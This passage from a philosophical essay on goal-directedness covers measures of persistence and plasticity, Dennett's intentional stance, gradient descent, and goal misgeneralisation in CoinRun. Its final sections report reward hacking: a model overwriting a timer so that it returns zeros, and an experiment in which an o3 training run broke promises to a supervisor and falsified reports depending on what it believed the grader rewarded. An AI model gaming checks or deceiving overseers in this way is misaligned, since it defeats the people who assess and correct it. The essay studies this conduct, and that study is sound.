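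### How Lee and McShea measure the two properties

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it should be possible to measure it. Lee and McShea define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves an entity makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. On an open line R is one half. An entity that moves at random scores 0 on average, and one that always moves closer scores 1. Near an edge R differs, because the edge rules out some moves.

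For plasticity, they plot the length of each path against the distance at which it began, fit a straight line, and take

Q = 1/S,

where S is the slope of the line. An entity that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and so a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds 2 centimetres to the path, plasticity is a half. Q measures how directly an entity reaches its goal, which is not quite what Nagel meant by plasticity.

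Lee and McShea's first data came from recordings of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, in a narrow channel with a chemical attractant at one end. They divided the channel into bands and checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up the gradient. In most bands, about 52 per cent of some 25,000 moves were up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.03 to 0.05. Persistence was about zero at the end with the most attractant and 0.16 at the end with the least, but they attributed both values to how they selected the recordings.

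Plasticity was much higher, at 0.71 for bacteria that reached one line across the channel and 0.50 for those that reached a line nearer the strong end. Lee and McShea ignored sideways swimming, which made the paths look straighter than they were, and left out every bacterium that did not reach the line during the recording. Both choices help to explain these figures.

In the second experiment, a person felt for a hidden source of heat under a metal plate with one finger. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 points about 2.5 centimetres apart, and the finger moved along the grid lines from the centre. Over 40 runs, the person first sensed the warmth at an average of 3.9 units from the source. Between 1 and 2 units away, 89 of 136 moves went closer, or 65 per cent. Chance would have given 38 per cent, so

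P = (0.654 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.379) = 0.44.

Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within 4 units of the source, and between 0.09 and 0.26 from 4 to 12 units away. Beyond that it ranged from −0.24 to 1, but these values were based on very few moves. Plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of starting distance added nearly six steps to the search. The grid lowered this figure a little, because the shortest route along it can be longer than the straight-line distance. For example, a source three points across and four up is five units away in a straight line but takes seven steps to reach.

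The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the bacteria and the person directly, because the tasks were so different. But they conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and that goal-directedness may have several components, as some psychologists think intelligence does.

### The ball's scores

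Under their method, a run ends when the entity first reaches the goal. A ball released from rest anywhere inside the rim rolls straight down, so every move takes it closer to the goal and G/N is 1. Persistence is then (1 − R)/(1 − R), which is 1 for any R below 1. The path is exactly as long as the starting distance, so plasticity is also 1, which is the highest possible score on both measures.

One could object that the ball's end state is resting at the bottom, not passing through it. In the bowl from the earlier example, each swing carries the ball about 80 per cent as far as the one before. By the time it has almost stopped, it has travelled about 8.9 times its starting distance, which gives a plasticity of 0.11. It spends 52 per cent of its time moving inwards and 48 per cent moving outwards, so its persistence is 0.05, about the same as that of the bacteria. But a marble in thick syrup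 would still get perfect scores, because it creeps down without overshooting.

| Case | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, most of the channel | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.50 or 0.71 |
| Person, within 4 units of the heat | 0.39 to 0.48 | 0.18, from all distances |
| Ball, until it first reaches the bottom | 1 | 1 |
| Ball, until it comes to rest | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Marble in syrup, until it comes to rest | 1 | 1 |

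R is meant to remove the effect of forces unrelated to the goal, and a sceptic could say that the slope of the bowl is one of them. Anything that rolled would go down the slope, so R would then be 1 and the formula would give zero divided by zero. Whether the ball scores 1 or has no score therefore depends on whether one has already decided that the slope directs it towards a goal.

Lee and McShea deny that their measures can identify goal-directed systems, and they set no score above which a system counts as one. They intend the measures for comparing systems that everyone already accepts as goal-directed, and they postpone defining goal-directedness without ruling out a definition. Anyone taking the measurements must know beforehand where the goal is. The ball's perfect scores therefore neither support nor refute the claim that it has a goal.

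### What the view costs

McShea excludes trends that are due to chance or to a mathematical limit, such as the fact that no animal can have fewer than zero legs, so Nagel's fear that the word "goal" would no longer distinguish anything is overstated here too. But the class of things McShea counts as goal-directed is still very large. It includes the coronavirus's tendency to gain the chemical unit U in its genetic material when it mutates. The share of U rises until natural selection holds it back, and it rises again if something reduces it. This is much like the flask in which A and B settle at fixed proportions.

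McShea replies that there may be less to goal-directedness than people suppose, and that if it comes in degrees, an animal's wants can still rank far above a ball's rolling. The first reply is honest, but it gives up the distinction Nagel set out to explain. The second depends on whether the ranking is correct.

The heating system with a broken boiler is another problem for this view. As the room cools straight to the 5 degrees outside, the system scores 1 on both measures, and it scored no higher when the heating worked. A supporter can reply that the system has lost one goal and acquired another, and that "broken" refers to its function, which is separate from its goal. This reply suits the torpedo that turned on its own ship better than the room, because if the system's goal had changed, nobody could say that the heating was still trying to keep the room warm.

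Heylighen's condition rules out 5 degrees as a goal, because a room at the outside temperature is in equilibrium. But if the switch sticks and the boiler stays on, the room settles at 35 degrees, far from equilibrium, and returns there after every draught. The fault has again given the heating system a new goal, unless the requirement of autonomy excludes the whole system.

The third problem is that the simplest things score highest. A falling rock scores 1 on both of Lee and McShea's measures, well above a bacterium looking for food. Babcock ranks the rock below the ball and the ball below the bacterium, on the ground that a thing is more goal-directed the more it can stray from its path and still return. Straying lowers the score on Lee and McShea's measures. Babcock's ranking and these measures are not strictly inconsistent, because being able to recover from a detour is different from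 making one. But this means that the existing measures do not capture the degrees of goal-directedness that the view needs.

### Which dimensions to add

McShea suggests measuring how complex the field is, how many dimensions it has and how specific a target the entity can follow. The ball does well on specificity because it reaches a single point with great accuracy, but McShea wonders whether pursuing a more general goal might be the greater achievement. Counting dimensions also gives odd results. A mattress with a thousand separate springs has a thousand dimensions and returns to flat from any pattern of dents, but nobody would call it more purposeful than a mattress with ten springs.

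Following Babcock's idea, we could measure the range of disturbances from which a system recovers. If range means distance, the rock again ranks highest, because on an airless moon it falls to the ground from hundreds of kilometres up. Flint instead counts the different ways in which one can disturb a system, and also considers how large a disturbance it can absorb. But a ball also reaches the bottom after someone has painted it. If we count only changes that would have kept the system from its end state had it not compensated, we exclude paint but still include barriers. The robot then ranks above the ball, as it should, and so do most animals. The droplets in the maze would still rank low, because they never have to deal with an obstacle.

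Flint's other useful measure is retargetability, or whether a tiny change to a system would give it a different target. Altering a few memory registers sends the robot's ball somewhere else, whereas moving the bottom of a valley takes a great deal of digging. A thermostat is easy to retarget because it has a dial. A tree is in between, since retargeting it would require changing the genes in all its cells.

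These two measures give the ball the low score most people would give it, but they are graded versions of conditions that other philosophers used to exclude the ball altogether. An unshaken ball cannot get past a barrier and has no separate setting to alter, so it scores close to 0 on both. It scores 1 on persistence and 1 on plasticity. The average of the four scores is about a half, which is hardly a small degree, and their product is almost 0. A supporter can refuse to combine the scores, as one might refuse to reduce intelligence to a single number, and compare systems on one measure at a time. But then "goal-directed to a small degree" misdescribes the ball, which has two of the properties in full and hardly any of the other two.

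## The view that goals are ascribed by observers

Calling the ball slightly goal-directed still assumes that there is a fact about how goal-directed it is. Some philosophers doubt this. They think that mechanics gives us all the facts about the ball's movement, and that whether the ball also has a goal depends on how people find it natural or useful to describe it.

Nagel took this possibility seriously, although he went on to defend the system-property view. Suppes quotes Nagel's passage about rising smoke in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*. In it, Nagel left open whether the distinction "invariably has an identifiable objective basis" and wondered whether people might often classify the same system differently, depending on their perspective and assumptions. But some of these classifications may be wrong, and the physicists who attributed a goal to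 smoke may have been mistaken.

### Okasha's doubts about a natural kind

A natural kind, such as gold, is a class whose members share an underlying nature, so studying some of them teaches us about the rest. Okasha observes that Nagel and Mayr both took goal-directed things to form such a class, and assumed they already knew what belonged to it, apart from a few hard cases. He gives three reasons for doubt.

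1. Biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed", though they use "function" constantly.
2. The class is very mixed. It is supposed to include dividing embryos, healing tissue, migrating birds, people writing articles and running engines, which reach their end states in quite different ways.
3. Psychological studies suggest that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, and philosophers may share this tendency.

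Okasha admits that the first reason proves little, because a biologist can attribute a goal without using the word. From the other two he develops a projectivist view, on which people project goals onto nature instead of finding them there. A firefly's mating display and an immune system's production of T cells may have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke in us. Both look as if someone were aiming at a result or had designed the process to reach one. Woodfield required the inner cause of the behaviour to resemble wanting, but for a projectivist the resemblance can be entirely in how the behaviour strikes us.

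Projectivism easily explains why most people deny that the ball has a goal, since a rolling ball does not remind them of anyone trying to do something. Slightly different movements might remind them of that. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box, and nearly everyone described the shapes as chasing, fighting or hiding.

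However, a class can be objective without being a natural kind. Pendulum clocks and quartz clocks work differently, and understanding one tells us little about the other, but whether a clock keeps good time does not depend on what we think of it. The variety of goal-directed things therefore suggests that goal-directedness is a poor subject for a single scientific theory, which is a weaker claim than that we project goal-directedness onto things. The third reason is limited in a similar way, since people also see faces in clouds, and this is no reason to doubt that other people have faces. Okasha leaves the matter open, and would accept goal-directedness as objective if its instances shared an inner representation of the goal.

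Even if goals are projected, talking about them may be useful. Okasha contrasts the view that such talk is an anthropomorphic bias that science should remove with the view that it is a valuable heuristic, which can aid discovery and need not be literally true. One of his examples is the claim that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the young will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them. A biologist who doesn't believe that rats reason about resources can still use this description to predict, for example, that mothers will kill weak young more readily when food is short. An experiment could test that prediction.

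Talk of goals can become a bias, as the *Portia* spider shows. It may have been reasonable at first to guess that the spider plans its detours. Once experiments had shown that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines, continuing to talk of planning would have hidden how the spider works. So whether goal talk helps or misleads depends partly on the animal, which is hard to explain if goals are only a matter of our reactions.

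### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) makes the usefulness of goal talk the test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. He distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. When we take the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its material state and the laws of physics. When we take the design stance, we assume that it will do what it is designed to do, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, the design stance fails and we have to go back to physics.

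The third strategy is the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour, and that nothing else has to be true of it.

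Suppose we treat the ball as an agent that wants to be at the bottom of the bowl and knows where the bottom is. We would correctly predict that it will go there, but "it rolls downhill until it can go no lower" is just as short and gives the same result. Treating the ball as an agent also gets the details wrong. An agent that wanted to be at the bottom would stop there, whereas the ball rolls past it and swings for several seconds. Such an agent would also climb the one-millimetre lip of the dent described earlier, while a ball caught there stays where it is. We could add that the ball mistakes the dent for the bottom, but our only reason to say so would be that it had not moved.

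Dennett gives a similar case, in which we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that it would, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

With a chess program, the same strategy saves a great deal of work. In an earlier essay, *Intentional Systems*, Dennett called a physical account of a chess-playing computer "pointless and herculean", because the machine has far too many physical variables. Treating it as a player that wants to win is much easier. A typical position might offer 30 legal moves, and Dennett thinks perhaps six of them have any merit. Identifying one move out of 30 takes log₂30, or about 4.9 bits of information, while identifying one out of six takes about 2.6. If the program always chose one of the six, a record of 40 of its moves would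 need about 103 bits instead of 196. For the ball, a short equation already gives the whole path, so ascribing a goal to it saves no work.

One might object that, on this view, whether something has a goal depends on who is watching. A heating engineer gains nothing from thinking that a thermostat wants the room warm, though the thought may help a householder. Robert Nozick developed this objection by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do by tracking particles. Like the engineer with the thermostat, they would gain nothing from thinking that we have beliefs, so it might seem that from their point of view we had none.

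Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They could still fail to see that he could have placed the same order through countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is, in Dennett's words, "perfectly objective".

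In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, even if nobody ever thinks of that description. The website Geometry Matters illustrates the idea with six images of a checkerboard, each noisier than the last and each 65 kilobytes in size. Compression reduces the clean image to 1 kilobyte and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58, but it cannot shrink the last one at all. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects that the way data scientists work complicates Dennett's treatment of simple models as compressed versions of fine detail.

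The ball raises another difficulty, because its return to the bottom from endlessly many starting points is also a real pattern, and a Martian who followed only the molecules in the glass could miss it. A real pattern is therefore not enough to give a system a goal, and Dennett needs his further claim that some patterns can be described only from the intentional stance. The broker's order seems to be one of these, because no list of finger movements captures what all the ways of placing it have in common. The ball's pattern doesn't require the intentional stance, because "downhill" describes it completely.

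*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition that makes this difference clearer. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of stimulus, and probably no single mechanism covers all these cases and nothing else. They have in common that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A thermostat's responses need no such unifying account, because one mechanism explains them all, just as the slope explains the ball's movement. Whether the condition is met depends on the system, not on the observer's skill. It can be met to different degrees. A house with both a boiler and an electric heater has two mechanisms for keeping warm, but listing them takes hardly more words than saying that the house wants to be warm.

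A goal can also predict behaviour well and still be the wrong one. A forum post, *Goal-directedness*, gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wants to be in the trap" may predict the wasp's path better than "it wants sugar". A weak chess player who usually loses might likewise seem to be trying to lose. The post proposes including the limits of an agent's knowledge and reasoning in the explanation. Dennett's procedure already does part of this, because it ascribes to the wasp only the beliefs it has had a chance to acquire. The two explanations of the wasp's behaviour can also be told apart by putting an empty trap beside an open dish of sugar water, since a wasp that wants sugar will go to the dish rather than the trap.

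### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither a system's behaviour nor its internals give an objective measure of goal-directedness. The behavioural measure they mainly criticise is one that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. It counts a system as directed at an outcome to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming that it optimises for that outcome.

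Imagine a mouse on a grid with cheese in one square. At each step it can go in four directions. In a simplified version of the measure, its score is the average of

log₂(4p),

where p is the probability that the cheese hypothesis gave to the move the mouse actually made. If the hypothesis does no better than chance, p is one quarter and the score is 0. If it is certain of every move and always right, the score is 2.

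Without the cheese, no move is better than any other, so p is one quarter whatever the mouse does, and a mouse that is searching hard scores 0, the same as one that is wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. But an experimenter can put the cheese back and test the same mouse again. Their objection also depends on there being a real difference between the mouse that is searching and the one that is not, so it counts against the measure but doesn't show that there is no fact to measure.

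A second case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The ball in the bowl is much like this mouse. If we treat each direction of movement as an option, a ball released from rest takes the downward option every time and gets the highest score until it first reaches the bottom. If we treat the slope as part of the surroundings, the ball has no options and scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how we model the system. Lee and McShea's measure of persistence had the same weakness, because its value for the ball depended on whether we counted the slope as chance.

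Their next argument concerns how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today, or only to stop being hungry. In general, it is hard to tell a goal that consists of conditions p₁ to pₙ from one that adds a further condition pₙ₊₁. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals, for example by feeding the mouse something else first and seeing whether it still heads for the cheese, but not all of them. In some cases there may be no fact to find, since a mouse that has never met mozzarella may have no settled disposition towards it. Dennett accepts such gaps and adds that where they occur is an objective matter. These gaps don't undermine coarser facts about goals, since a mouse can clearly be after food and not water even if there is no fact about which cheese it prefers.

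Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice on the grid. If the mice compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity can be objective even if it is too hard to compute. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, though nobody knows the answer.

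They point out that many different mechanisms inside a system can produce the same goal, and that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might search for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode their goals directly.

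The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A linear network with two layers and weight matrices W₁ and W₂ turns an input x into W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, changes the raw weights but leaves every output the same. A classifier given only the raw weights may therefore miss a difference that is obvious from the product W₂W₁. Another test would be to give each network some points to sort. If the two groups of networks sort them differently, the classifier missed an objective difference. If they sort them the same way, there was little for it to find. In either case, it is doubtful that a device for sorting points has a goal at all.

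Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard appeal to Dennett. They take his view to rule out objective measurement because several interpretations of a system can predict it equally well. They say a measurement reveals only a relation between the system and the framework someone uses to model it. They may be right, but a relation can be objective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on the key and the lock, not on anyone's opinion. Their argument does rule out a single score that holds under every way of modelling the system, and the ball's two scores illustrate why.

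### Goals that nobody has noticed

To exclude the marble, a defender of the behavioural test might say that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only relative to human interest in it. Bedau objects that goals would then depend on the existence of humans. But falcons surely hunted before there were any people. Dennett can agree, because he holds that the patterns are there "whether or not we care to see them". Anyone who had taken the intentional stance towards an early falcon would have predicted its turns, just as salt would have dissolved in water before anyone tried it.

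Bedau's second objection is that some organisms will probably never be discovered, and nobody takes an interest in their goals. The same answer applies to an undiscovered worm on the sea floor if only a goal would unify the ways it looks for food. But if the worm's goal involved something for which people had no concept, Dennett would have to rely on the idea that a description can exist even if nobody is able to devise it, which makes "ascribed by observers" a rather misleading name for his view.

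The third objection is that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal. Dennett's view supports Bedau here. A gambler may care a lot whether the roulette ball lands on 17, but supposing that the ball wants to land there does not help him predict where it will stop. This case is harder for Okasha's projectivist, because a gambler on a losing streak may well feel that the ball is avoiding his number. To call that feeling a mistake, the projectivist has to say which reactions are appropriate, and the obvious standard is whether they help anyone predict the ball.

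## What settles during training and what the trained system pursues

A neural network in training behaves somewhat like the ball in the bowl. Its developers can start from almost any random settings, and after enough steps the network makes few errors on its training examples. If they scramble some of the settings halfway through, further training usually repairs the damage. Training is therefore plastic and persistent with respect to a low error rate. The training process and the finished network are different systems, however, so this does not show that the finished network aims at whatever its training rewarded.

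### Gradient descent as a rolling ball

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and a large network has billions of them. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Repeating this many times is called gradient descent, and Flint's program uses the same method to find the square root of two. Training is usually pictured as a ball rolling into a valley, where each place in the landscape is a possible set of weights and the height of the ground is the loss.

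The picture is easiest to check with a single weight θ, whose best value is θ*, and the loss

½λ(θ − θ*)²,

where λ is the curvature of the valley. The gradient is λ(θ − θ*), so after a step of size η the remaining error is

(1 − ηλ)(θ − θ*).

If λ is 10, a step size of 0.05 halves the error at each step, and ten steps reduce it to about a thousandth of its starting value. A step size of 0.15 multiplies the error by −0.5, so the weight crosses the bottom at each step but still gets closer to it. At 0.2, the weight bounces between the same two points forever. At 0.25, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, and after ten steps it is about 58 times as large as at the start.

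With very small steps, the weights move slowly down the slope of the loss without overshooting. With larger steps, unlike a ball in a bowl, they can swing more and more widely, because a computer measures the slope and moves them using its own supply of electricity. It overshoots if it moves them too far on one measurement, as a heater does when its thermometer lags. Training therefore meets the condition the ball failed, which is having a sensor that controls a separate supply of energy. Developers can also change the loss without changing the rest of the program, so it works like a thermostat's dial. Anyone who counts a thermostat as goal-directed should also count the computer and the weights together as goal-directed during training, with low loss as their goal.

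In practice, the program usually estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) models this as a particle that moves over the landscape while a random force jostles it. If β is the share of each step that carries over into the next, the particle has mass ½η(1 + β) and friction 1 − β. This particle is a better model of training than the ball in the usual picture, but it does not come to rest. Kunin and colleagues took five image-recognition networks whose performance had levelled off and trained them for ten more passes through the data. The weights kept moving at a steady speed, and their squared distance from where they began those passes grew as a power of the number of steps. Training holds performance steady while the weights keep changing, much as the flask of A and B returned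 to a fixed proportion but not to a fixed amount.

### The edge of stability

In the example with one weight, any step longer than 2/λ makes the error grow. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that a network can train well even when its steps exceed that limit in some directions. They measured a network's "sharpness", the curvature in the most steeply curved direction, while training it without batch noise. In one experiment, they trained a small network to sort 5,000 photographs with a step of 0.01, which puts the limit on sharpness at 200. The sharpness rose past 200, and the weights began to swing more and more widely, as the formula predicts. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, but it then resumed its fall, with many ups and downs, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit. When they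 shortened the steps partway through a run, which raised the limit to 300, the sharpness immediately began to climb again.

A network with only two weights shows how growing swings can cure themselves. Let its output be xy and the right answer 1, so the loss is

½(xy − 1)².

Every pair with xy = 1 is perfect, so the best weights form a curve, and the sharpness at each point on the curve is x² + y². With a step of 0.25, the limit is 8. Suppose training starts at x = 3 and y = 0.34, close to a perfect pair where the sharpness is 9.1. The error xy − 1 starts at 0.02 and swings more widely for 17 steps, until it reaches about 0.86. But each step also multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)², so wide swings make the two weights more equal and the valley less sharp. The swings then die away, and the weights settle near x = 2.56 and y = 0.39, where the sharpness is 6.7. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability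 Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that such simple problems often finish well below the limit, whereas full networks finish just below it. They construct a simple function that behaves like the full networks.

A ball placed at x = 3 and y = ⅓ would have stayed there, because nowhere is lower. Gradient descent leaves that point, and where it ends up depends on its step size. So a low loss does not determine the weights. This makes no difference in this tiny network, since every pair of weights that minimizes the loss gives the same output. But in a large network, two sets of weights can give the same outputs on every training example and different outputs on other inputs.

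### The weights and the policy

When training ends, developers usually fix the weights and use the network as a policy. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum post, observes that such a system no longer learns and only chooses actions, while people keep doing both at once. Nothing in a fixed policy measures the loss. If someone overwrites a tenth of its weights, no process restores them, so the policy is not persistent with respect to low loss. It may still be plastic and persistent with respect to something else, such as reaching a door.

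A locksmith who files a key until it turns in the lock can start from many blanks and recover from a slip of the file, but the finished key does not aim to open the lock. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is similar. Its training reached a low loss by gradient descent, but the trained network only labels whichever picture comes next. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that it therefore pursues no goal. Training is equally plastic whether it produces a classifier or a policy that plays a game, so this plasticity cannot be evidence that the product aims at anything. It is evidence that the product will do well in situations like those of its training, and several different aims might explain that success.

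### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game with program-generated levels. The policy controls a figure that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the figure still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the policy kept its skills in the new levels but seemed to use them for a different goal.

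There was nothing wrong with the reward. In training, a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads right both earn 10 points on every level, so the reward gives gradient descent no reason to favour either. Suppose a fraction f of the levels have the coin in a random place, and a policy that only heads right hits such a coin by accident with probability b. On average it then earns

10f(1 − b)

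points less per level than a perfect coin-seeker. If f is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.2 points. Yet when Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin in just 2 per cent of training levels, the policy became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere.

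It is less clear whether the original policy responded to the coin at all. It missed the coin less often than a player who could not see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a similar policy on 100,000 levels and found an advantage of 3.63 per cent over its own baseline, but suggests that the policy may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

The training method had two parts, an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to correct the actor. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through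 the wall all 114 times it got there. A single reward had produced an actor that tended to go right and a critic that gave its highest estimates near the wall.

Two other games produced similar results. In one, a policy learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and when it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. In the other, the policy used keys to open chests and earned points only for the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it tried to pick up the keys in the corner display, which showed the ones it already had.

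These experiments give stronger evidence of what training failed to instil than of what it did instil. "Go right" need not be a goal, since a large enough set of reflexes would produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues distinguish agents from devices by comparing how probable a path is if the system was heading for some reward with how probable it is if the system was following an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid maze, their test gave a policy that kept going to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that got stuck when its starting place changed scored 0.07. But the test uses only the path, so a ball that rolled to the same square from the same starting points would also score 0.9999.

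### Whether policies come to pursue reward

Neither the coin nor the wall is the reward itself, which is a number inside the training program. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that policies do not generally come to aim at that number. His argument starts from what the number does. In the simplest methods, if the policy takes an action to which it gave a probability p, and the reward is R, training changes the score that determines p by

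ηR(1 − p).

The reward sets how much stronger the tendency becomes. It is not an input to the policy, and the formula does not require the policy to represent it. In this respect, the policy closely resembles the simple model of a rat's habit, which leaves out the food's present value.

Suppose a robot puts litter in a bin because it detects litter nearby, and a trainer then presses a reward button. Training strengthens the link between detecting litter and binning it. It could strengthen a plan to earn reward only if the robot already had such a plan. Turner adds that a robot that had come to care about clean streets would have a reason not to seize the button, because rewarding itself for pressing the button would gradually replace its care for the streets.

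Selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that goes with reward during training, such as reaching the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues make the same point about evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports that the writer Gwern rejected Turner's claim and held that reward is the target of a broad range of learning methods. Butlin describes a program that fits Gwern's view, called R-Max, which keeps a table of the reward it expects in each state and another of where each action leads. It calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and starts on the best one, so it represents reward and chooses actions to get it. Turner's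 original argument was about methods without such a model, so he and Gwern disagree less than they seem to.

Language models are a harder case for Turner because they learn from text before any training by reward begins. Some of that text is about rewards and AI systems, so a plan to earn reward may already be available for training to strengthen. Turner has accepted this, but he still distinguishes a model that games a test, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code, from one that pursues the reward signal itself. He thinks nearly all known cases are of the first kind. In the discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, a commenter objects that one model, which had to minimise the time a computation took, overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. The timer was part of the scoring, so this case is hard to classify as only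 gaming a test.

The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They tested whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward. They first trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how a model behaves, so neither copy could simply imitate them.

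Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to complete its coding task. At a late stage of training, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the other copy. At an early stage, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap also widened between the early and late stages in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. For trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, it widened on average, although the increase was uncertain on some coding tests. When the documents set the leaders against users or a fictional law, the gap changed much less, so later stages were not simply better at absorbing documents.

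This design resembles experiments that devalue a rat's food. The experimenters changed the information about what an action would earn, without letting the model practise the action, and checked whether its behaviour changed. At the late stage, its behaviour did change, which a fixed habit of finishing tasks cannot explain. By contrast, longer training had made Adams's rats less sensitive to devaluation.

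The result counts against the view that training by reward instills only habits of doing the task. At least in this run, continued training made the model's behavior depend more on what it thought the grader wanted, even when its developers wanted something else. The result does not refute Turner's claim about the reward signal, because a model that does what it expects a grader to approve of need not care about the number the grader produces. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid being modified.

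### Whether training is a selection history

On the historical view, a policy's goal depends on why training kept the dispositions it has. This assumes that training is a kind of selection, which is not obvious. Gradient descent normally adjusts one network rather than generating many, testing them and discarding the worse ones. In supervised learning, where each example comes with its right answer, the program calculates how each weight should change. A weight takes its new value because of that calculation, not because the network has already performed well with that value.

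Butlin nevertheless thinks that training can give a network functions. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can produce functions, as natural selection does. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. Butlin admits that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect. The analogy would not satisfy Garson, who requires a population whose members affect one another's prospects.

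Training by reward comes closer, because there actions compete with each other. The probabilities of all the actions open to a policy add up to 1, so if reward raises the probability of jumping right from 0.5 to 0.6, the total probability of the other actions must fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The policy tries different actions, and those that get more reward become more common while the rest become less common. *Reward is the optimization target*, a forum reply to Turner, points out that researchers add a selection pressure from outside the network when they choose among training methods. In the discussion, one participant doubts that this pressure is strong enough to produce policies that care about reward.

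If training confers functions, the CoinRun policy's tendency to run right has the function of getting the coin, because the tendency lasted through training by getting the coin. The policy would then be malfunctioning in the altered levels, like the bacteria in a reversed magnetic field, and in both cases knowing the function doesn't help predict the next move.

For Butlin, a goal requires more than a function. The system must have learned to produce outputs because they lead to later reward. His main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. For each action in each state, it estimates the total reward that will follow. After acting, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

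R + γQ′ − Q,

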